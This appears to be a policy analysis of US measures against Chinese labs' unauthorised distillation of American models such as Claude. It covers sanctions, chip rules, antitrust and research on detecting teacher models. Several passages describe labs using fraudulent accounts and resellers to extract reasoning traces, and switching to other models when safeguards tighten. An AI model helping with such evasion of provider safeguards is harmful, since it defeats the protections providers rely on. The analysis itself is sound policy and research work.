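| Limits on computing power | laboratories that rent or import advanced chips | laboratories that never distilled suffer as well |

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, to the Entity List in January 2025 over its alleged help to the Chinese military. The listing evidently didn't stop the company from getting Claude accounts, since Anthropic traced millions of exchanges to it in the summer of 2026.

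Being on the Entity List didn't stop Zhipu from building strong models either. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee says that NIST considered one of Zhipu's models more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model yet released. The listing may still have slowed Zhipu down, since nobody knows what it would have built with unlimited American chips. But the case gives little reason to expect a listing to end distillation.

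Listing a laboratory would also create work for American companies. Just Security expects cloud providers, API intermediaries and model platforms to have to screen customers for ties to listed companies and their affiliates. The Huizenga bill would have officials consider any affiliate at least half owned by a distiller, which would make it harder to avoid the measures through a subsidiary.

Blocking sanctions would reach payments, hosting and licences, but their effect would vary a lot between companies. A private laboratory that sells mainly in China has little American property to freeze. Alibaba has more to lose, but the damage would spread to American investors and business customers who had nothing to do with Qwen. Just Security suggests that officials could limit that damage by giving firms time to end their dealings and by licensing some transactions.

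A narrower possibility is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. But a model's ordinary answers may not be trade secrets. To address this, IAPS proposes amending the Huizenga bill so that any company that officials identify under it is "deemed" to have engaged in activity connected to trade-secret theft.

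That would make sanctions easier to impose, but it would use a definition to settle a question that courts haven't answered. It could also treat a company that bought an ordinary subscription and trained on a few thousand finished answers like one that used deception to extract millions of hidden reasoning traces from Claude.

Prosecutors would face many of the same legal questions and a stricter standard of proof. Huxiu notes that they would have trouble reaching defendants overseas and proving that particular outputs gave a rival model its abilities. A criminal case could still be useful against a reseller who lives in a country that extradites suspects to the United States. Proving that the reseller used stolen cards or false documents would be easier than proving what a laboratory in Hangzhou did with the outputs.

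### Bargaining and punishment

A writer from the Law Reform Institute proposes in Just Security that the government start with the Entity List and increase the pressure if distillation continues. The next steps would be limited sanctions under emergency powers, then full blocking sanctions on the laboratories, and then measures against the resellers that supply them. The writer argues that the sanctions should be optional so that the President can postpone them, or offer to drop them if a laboratory changes its behaviour.

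Sceptics point to a long history of weak American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft, and Just Security accepts that as a fair warning. That history matters because a threat works only if its target believes it. By December the U.S. government had been publicly considering measures for more than seven months, and during that time Anthropic reported the largest campaigns against it.

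Discretion also lets a president give up the threat of penalties in exchange for something unrelated. In the spring, IAPS expected export controls to come up when Trump visited China in May. A president who wanted Chinese concessions on tariffs could offer leniency for distillers in return. That might be a good bargain for the United States, but it would not help Anthropic, and laboratories would learn that penalties depended on the state of trade talks.

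It would also be hard to know whether a laboratory had kept an agreement to stop. Just Security suggests that laboratories might give "verifiable commitments", but American providers can't see what a Chinese laboratory trains on, and a drop in suspicious traffic could mean either that the laboratory had stopped or that it had found a better reseller. Serious verification would require inspectors to examine training data in China, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept while its commerce ministry calls the charges groundless.

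Sanctions on named companies also miss much of the spread of capabilities. Just Security cites a study of the Chinese AI industry that found that a few leading laboratories extract capabilities, which others then adopt through published techniques and downloadable models. The House committees say that American firms are also helping to supply data for training Chinese models. A law that punishes only foreign distillers would not reach those suppliers.

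IAPS puts more weight on changing the bill and tightening chip controls. Besides the trade-secret amendment, it wants agencies to be allowed to share evidence, so that information a company gives the Commerce Department can inform another agency's sanctions decision. This seems sensible, provided the company knows in advance where its customers' data might go.

Another IAPS amendment would bar federal agencies from using models made by an entity of concern, with exceptions for national security and research. The problem is that the bill's definition includes any company headquartered in China, so the ban would apply even to a Chinese laboratory that had never distilled anything. IAPS also wants to forbid indirect use, which could include using an American coding assistant built partly on Kimi. A procurement office might have no easy way to find out which models such a product was built on.

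Banning all Chinese models from government computers gives no Chinese laboratory a reason to stop distilling. Limiting the ban to companies on the attackers list would give laboratories that incentive. There may be good security reasons to keep out all Chinese models, but a separate law could deal with that general risk.

### Sharing information between competitors

American AI companies already have a place to discuss distillers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that members were sharing only limited information about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

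Exchanges of information between competitors can raise antitrust concerns, since the companies may use the information to fix prices or divide up customers. Unless an exchange is plainly an attempt to do so, courts usually weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. According to Just Security, companies could probably justify sharing the signs of a fraudulent account network or a new method of avoiding detection. But their lawyers would have to examine each exchange separately, and a cautious lawyer may take a week to review information that is useful for only a day.

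In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. Congress put that protection into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for similar guidance on distillation, and a Just Security article proposes that Congress then add a legal safe harbour.

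IAPS is more cautious and would have the government first investigate whether antitrust and privacy law actually prevent useful sharing, then recommend changes if they do. Under NSTM-4, the government will help companies coordinate, but a memorandum can't protect them from an antitrust lawsuit. The Huizenga bill creates a confidential channel between each company and the Commerce Department but doesn't address direct sharing between companies.

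The caution is reasonable because the forum's members sell competing products and have similar bans on training competing models. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that one payment card is linked to 300 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI can check its own records for the card and decide what to do, which protects both companies without much harm to anyone else. But if the two agreed to ban every customer that either of them suspected, one mistake could shut an innocent start-up out of most of the best models. A safe harbour could cover sharing this kind of information and exclude agreements to ban customers jointly.

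### Chip restrictions, but no penalty for distillation

The most substantial measure of the autumn concerned computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House China committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them.

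The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It applies whether or not a company has distilled an American model, so it isn't a penalty for distillation.

Five days later, on 24 November, the government listed Alibaba's unit in Singapore for suspected chip diversion. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had found, but that accusation was not the reason for the listing.

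| Date in 2026 | Measure | Did it penalise a company for distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | NSTM-4 | no, it directed American agencies |
| 24 April | message to Beijing and warnings to other governments | no, it was diplomacy |
| June | NSPM-11 | no, it directed American agencies |
| 8 September | advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI | no, it made accusations and recommended defences |
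| 19 November | rule on overseas chips | no, it applied regardless of distillation |
| 24 November | listing of Alibaba's Singapore unit | no, the reason was suspected chip diversion |

On 20 November the two House committees were still recommending that the government penalize illicit extraction. They mentioned no existing penalty, which suggests there was none. The government may have opened secret investigations or prepared charges under seal, but these wouldn't deter other laboratories that didn't know about them.

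The chip rule may still hurt distillers more than a penalty aimed at them would. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). No account ban has been shown to have an effect that large. But the estimate comes from people close to a company that would like the rule relaxed, and many laboratories have found ways around earlier restrictions.

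IAPS argues that chips help distillers expand their campaigns and use what they collect. It says DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 in China on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation of chips, and probably also relied on distillation. If so, DeepSeek needed both, and taking away the chips would make Claude's answers less useful to it.

A shortage of chips gives a laboratory more reason to buy Claude's answers or forward its customers' questions to Claude. The November rule could therefore make Chinese models worse but their developers keener to distil. Account controls would have to improve at the same time to prevent that.

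Congress may go further. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the December defence bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. The bill would also make businesses track their chips and push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott had received Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba, but a separate controversy about Nvidia drove support for the chip measures.

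### Beijing's answer

China says that distillation is common, that the accusations are baseless and that Washington applies a double standard. It made this case at talks in Chengdu in July, in a commerce ministry statement on 27 July, and in the ministry's reply to the joint advisory on 9 September. The ministry also threatened countermeasures in September.

The legal part of this answer has some merit. No American court has held that training on another model's outputs is illegal in itself, and there would be little need for the House bill if existing law clearly covered the practice. But the companies are also accused of using thousands of accounts with false identities to get those outputs, and the fact that distillation is common doesn't explain those accounts.

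The ministry's complaint of a double standard also applies to the Huizenga bill, which would punish foreign companies for conduct it leaves unpunished in American ones. The bill's supporters could reply that American providers can sue American distillers and that governments normally reserve economic sanctions for foreigners. Both points are true and are reasons to treat the companies differently, but they don't make distillation by an American company any more acceptable to the provider whose model is distilled.

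China could retaliate by restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which the House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that were hard to track. If Beijing restricted access, American companies that had built products on Kimi or Qwen would have to keep using old versions or pay more for an American model.

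Such a restriction would conflict with another Chinese goal. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Foreign developers would have less reason to adopt Chinese models if they expected to lose access to the next version. A restriction also could not withdraw anything already published.

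## Z.AI's delayed model and how much distillation contributes

On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay a leading Chinese model. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, with roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to The Business Times, two people familiar with the matter said the model was behind schedule, and one of them partly blamed safeguards that had become more effective. Z.AI did not immediately respond.

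Until then, most of the evidence that enforcement works had come from American companies, such as Anthropic's estimate that new defences had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic can measure what leaves its own systems, but not how much the loss affects a laboratory in Beijing, which is what Reuters' source described.

### Why GLM-5.5 is late

The source is anonymous, so readers can't tell whether this person saw Z.AI's training schedule or heard about it second-hand. Someone loyal to the company might also prefer to blame American safeguards rather than its own engineers. But three U.S. agencies had accused Z.AI of distillation eleven weeks earlier, so it was awkward for the source to admit that the company was counting on American outputs, which makes the explanation somewhat more believable.

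Even if the source is right, the safeguards explain only a short delay. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, which would have made it about a month late. The source expected the new U.S. rule on overseas chips to cause the longer delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Z.AI was already short of chips before that rule. It has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the company's previous large model. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Z.AI has also partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. A project like this could easily run a month late even if Anthropic had done nothing.

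The same Reuters report cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said that safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond. If this account is true, the safeguards were strong enough to make Moonshot switch to distilling other models, which takes time. Switching also limits the harm to Moonshot, because it loses only the difference between Claude and the next-best model it can access. The source said Google's and Meta's latest releases had made that difference smaller.

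On 23 November, three days before the report, Z.AI released GLM-5.4. It built this model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, the delay to GLM-5.5 has hardly hurt Z.AI's customers. But Z.AI has a reason to praise GLM-5.4, because its flagship is late. GLM-5.4 also doesn't show that Z.AI can manage without American outputs, since Z.AI could have trained it on answers it had saved in the summer.

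The report is decent evidence that safeguards have made distillation slower and more expensive for two companies, but poor evidence of how much. The safeguards could have delayed Z.AI by a few weeks or hardly at all.

### Main reason or one of several

A U.S. official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and have stayed close both by distilling and by exploiting loopholes in export controls.

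The White House memorandum of April 2026 states that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Michael Kratsios also predicts better defences will undermine companies that build on "such fragile foundations". A finished model retains what it learned even if its developer loses access to Claude, so the loss would affect the developer's next model. A late GLM-5.5 is roughly what one would expect if Kratsios's prediction came true.

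The day after the memorandum, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the claim about performance had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing the cybersecurity skill of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. This example is enough to refute the idea that a distilled model must be worse at everything, but not the weaker claim that it will usually be worse overall.

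Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models don't show how much distillation contributes. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. By its approximate figures, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 26 points in September 2023 and by 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the lead had grown to 9 points. According to the U.S. agencies, several Chinese companies were running large distillation campaigns during 2025, so the gap was widening while they distilled, though it might have widened more if they hadn't. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation, and accepts that Chinese engineers have made real gains.

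Developers can also catch up quickly without training on a leading model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, several laboratories built their own within months. Chinese companies also learn from one another. According to people who spoke to AI Proem for *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, DeepSeek supplies a strong open base model and other companies close the rest of the gap through further training.

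How much distillation contributes depends largely on what a laboratory would use if it had no access to Claude. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that unauthorised distillation is mainly a quick fix for a lack of data, and that the first three companies Anthropic accused were all independent and struggling to get enough. That explanation is less convincing now that Anthropic has also accused Alibaba, which has plenty of data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, written by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese laboratories could pay experts in China to write comparable material. It says they distil because doing so is much cheaper and easier, and that Zyphra distils for the same reason. On this view, a complete block would raise Chinese laboratories' costs considerably but wouldn't keep the skills out of their models for long.

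### Converting computing power into months

People usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models as the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, which is how scaling01 defines it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. On that measure, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. No one has published an estimate of how much distillation shortened the gap.

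Epoch AI has roughly estimated how much computing power distillation saves. The largest savings came from DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models. Without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much initial training to get the same score on a set of hard science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more to get the same score on competition mathematics. Because the savings vary so much between the two tests, they are weak evidence about a model's overall ability.

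Broader comparisons gave smaller estimates. The open model Olmo 3 beat similar models while training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models also do well for their size, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy and guesses from it that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

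The factor of ten matters because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A simple calculation shows what distillation would have to contribute to be the main reason such companies stay close. Suppose the leaders use four times as much computing power every year. An advantage by a factor *s* is then worth

$$12\times\frac{\ln s}{\ln 4}\ \text{months}$$

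| | Months | As a factor of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Lag expected from a tenfold shortage | 20 | 10 |
| Average Chinese lag since 2023 | 7 | 2.2 |
| Difference | 13 | 4.5 |
| Half of the difference | 6.5 | 2.1 |

Something makes up for about 13 months, and distillation would have to account for more than half of that to be the main reason. It would do so if it saved slightly more than a factor of two, which is less than Epoch AI's guess, so the official's claim is not absurd.

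But the calculation favors the official's claim in two ways. Alibaba has far more computing power than MiniMax or Zhipu, so there is less for distillation to explain in its case. Savings from distillation also don't necessarily come from American outputs. The largest savings in Epoch AI's evidence came from training one Chinese model on another, using R1 and Qwen.

Some studies report much bigger savings because they leave out the computing used to build the models involved. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compares an estimated 1.2 million chip-hours to train an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters with about 622 for a distilled one, almost 2,000 times fewer. At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 training, 622 chip-hours would be enough to train on only about 16 billion tokens. That is too few to train a good language model from scratch, so the distilled model must have started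 from an already trained model.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives a fuller account. A team trained small models to match the token probabilities of its own larger model, Apertus-8B, and reports a saving of 2 to 10 times over comparable small models. Costs are in units of 10²² calculations:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training Apertus-8B, the teacher | 37 |
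| Computing the teacher's probabilities, once for all students | 1.4 |
| Training the 1.5-billion-parameter student | 0.8 |
| Training EuroLLM-1.7B, an ordinary model | 1.7 |
| Training SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model | 5.6 |

Charging the full cost of the probabilities to this student would bring its total to 2.2 units, more than EuroLLM's. The saving comes from using the same probabilities for several students. The teacher cost about 46 times as much to train as the student, which is why distilling someone else's model is attractive. A Chinese company using Claude's API avoids that cost, although it gets only text instead of probabilities.

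Epoch AI also looked for signs of dependence in research spending. A company that can learn from a leader's models should need fewer experiments of its own, so it should be able to spend a larger share of its computing power on final training runs. In figures the two companies published before going public, MiniMax's spending fits this pattern but Z.AI's doesn't. Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive because the comparison covers only three companies, but the figures don't support the idea that Z.AI had been skipping its own research.

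### What students learn

Imitation looked like a poor way to catch up at first. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested open models that researchers had fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but they improved much less at factual accuracy, coding and solving problems. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses because a wrong answer in ChatGPT's confident tone reads much like a right one.

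The largest data set in that study had about 150 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens per answer, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would contain about 2,000 times as many. The student models were also weak by later standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and ChatGPT's ordinary answers showed little of the reasoning behind them. The study attributed most of the gap to the students' base models, and suggested that a developer with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's behaviour.

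Two years later, Chinese and American developers had much better base models, and imitation began to give striking results in mathematics. The researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington who trained a reasoning model in 26 minutes used 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The training raised the score of their student model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they called s1, from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. They had chosen the 1,000 problems for difficulty, variety and quality, and the student solved only 11 when they picked the training problems at random.

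A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics. Qwen had presumably learned the mathematics already, and the traces taught it to reason at length and check its work.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a weaker student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on traces from three commercial models, then tested it on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
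|---|---|---|
| none | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training the small model on the traces instead of the answers alone raised its score by about 50 points on the easy problems and by 1 to 5 points on the hard ones. Apparently the model could follow the teachers' method when each step was simple, but seeing Claude carry out harder steps didn't enable it to do the same. The choice of teacher made little difference on the easy test, so Moonshot's reported move to Google's models might hurt it less than one would think, at least for skills that several models have.

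The size of the student has a similar effect. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen models of different sizes gave these scores, where GPQA is a test of graduate-level science with four choices per question:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
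| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but fell close to random guessing on GPQA, which requires a lot of knowledge. The MATH scores alone would make it look as if distillation had transferred nearly all of R1's ability.

### Identifying the teacher

A reliable way to identify which model's outputs were used to train another model would help in assessing almost every accusation in the dispute. Researchers have made progress on this, mostly with small models whose training history they know.

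*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method for picking a student model's most likely teacher from a list of candidates. The method needs the student's weights but not the teachers', which would suit K3, because anyone can download K3's weights but only Anthropic has Claude's.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) adds the student's base model, from before distillation, as a reference. Two models may find Claude's writing fairly predictable simply because both learned from the same web pages. What matters is how much more predictable it became during the suspected training. In its simplest form, for a text *y* by a candidate teacher, the comparison is

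$$\log p_{\text{student}}(y)-\log p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

and the candidate whose texts show the largest average rise is the likeliest teacher. The experiments covered 19 students and four candidates. To find clean pairs, the researchers mostly chose model families from different American companies, because they thought that most leading models may already have learned from one another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test K3. If its base model had already absorbed Claude's style, the reference would hide some of the evidence.

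Analyzing a model's reasoning gives a more detailed picture of distillation than analyzing its style. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual sentences in a student model's reasoning to the teacher model or to the student's earlier habits. When the researchers supplied the wrong teacher, they found fewer signs of a teacher's influence, so the method can identify the right teacher "to some extent". It works only partially with several teachers.

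Later training can also obscure the signs of distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) presents SCOUT, a method meant to identify the teacher even then, using only text from the student and the candidate teachers. The paper also notes that an earlier method, which identifies teachers by their grammatical patterns, has no built-in way to indicate that none of the candidates is the teacher. Given a list of Claude, GPT and Gemini, that method would name one of them even if the true teacher were DeepSeek's R1, which would be a serious flaw in a sanctions case.

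None of these methods measures how much ability a student model got from its teacher. A laboratory might train on a billion tokens of Claude's answers and gain mostly a recognisable writing style. It might also use Claude only to write tasks and grade attempts, and gain a lot of ability with few traces of Claude's prose.

### Following and overtaking

Imitation has a ceiling. If *p* is the teacher's distribution over the next token and *q* the student's, the training loss splits into two parts:

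$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first part, *H*, measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and the student can't change it. The second measures how far the student is from the teacher and is zero when they are identical. The formula doesn't reward a better answer than the teacher's, and training pushes the student to copy the teacher's mistakes too.

Developers can get a little above this ceiling without reinforcement learning. If a teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, a distiller can check the answers and train only on the correct ones. It can also take coding from one teacher and mathematics from another, which may be one reason Moonshot's list in the September advisory is so long. But a teacher still has to solve each problem before the student can copy the solution.

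A follower also loses time because it can't start collecting outputs until the leader releases a model, and then it has to train and test its own. Epoch AI uses three months as an example for the training run alone. Interconnects notes that leading laboratories also keep some models for internal use, partly to generate their own training data. Outsiders therefore can't query the best teacher models.

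The same delay leaves a follower further behind in capability when the leader improves faster. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which implies that the leaders gained about 2 points a month. If the leaders began to gain 4 points a month and the delay stayed at four months, the follower would be 16 points behind.

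A student model trained on a teacher's answers is not limited to the teacher's ability if it then undergoes reinforcement learning, which can lead it to solutions the teacher never produced. R1-Zero showed that a model can improve through reinforcement learning without worked solutions.

Student models have outperformed their teachers before. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. He thinks that saying Chinese models could never pass American ones because they distil is like saying Sonnet could never beat Opus. But Sonnet's developers could use Opus however they liked, while Chinese laboratories don't have that access to American models. Sonnet also passed a version of Opus that Anthropic hadn't updated yet, which is much easier than passing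 models that keep improving.

Overtaking U.S. models this way requires a lot of computing power, which is Chinese companies' scarcest resource. They have the methods to surpass the models they distill but may not have enough chips to use those methods at the necessary scale. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

Some Chinese commentators expect imitation to become less useful. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, credits engineering and distillation with China's rapid progress, but argues that the supply of American outputs is shrinking while leading laboratories are starting to use AI to improve AI. It concludes that China needs a complete research cycle of its own. If American laboratories can do more research with models they haven't released, a follower that sees only the released ones will miss more each year.

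tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest asking what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do by itself from what it gets from the United States, which includes smuggled chips as well as distilled outputs. A laboratory that could only imitate would catch up with the last American release and then stall. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI would probably keep going, since they can all run reinforcement learning, but how fast would depend mostly on their chips.
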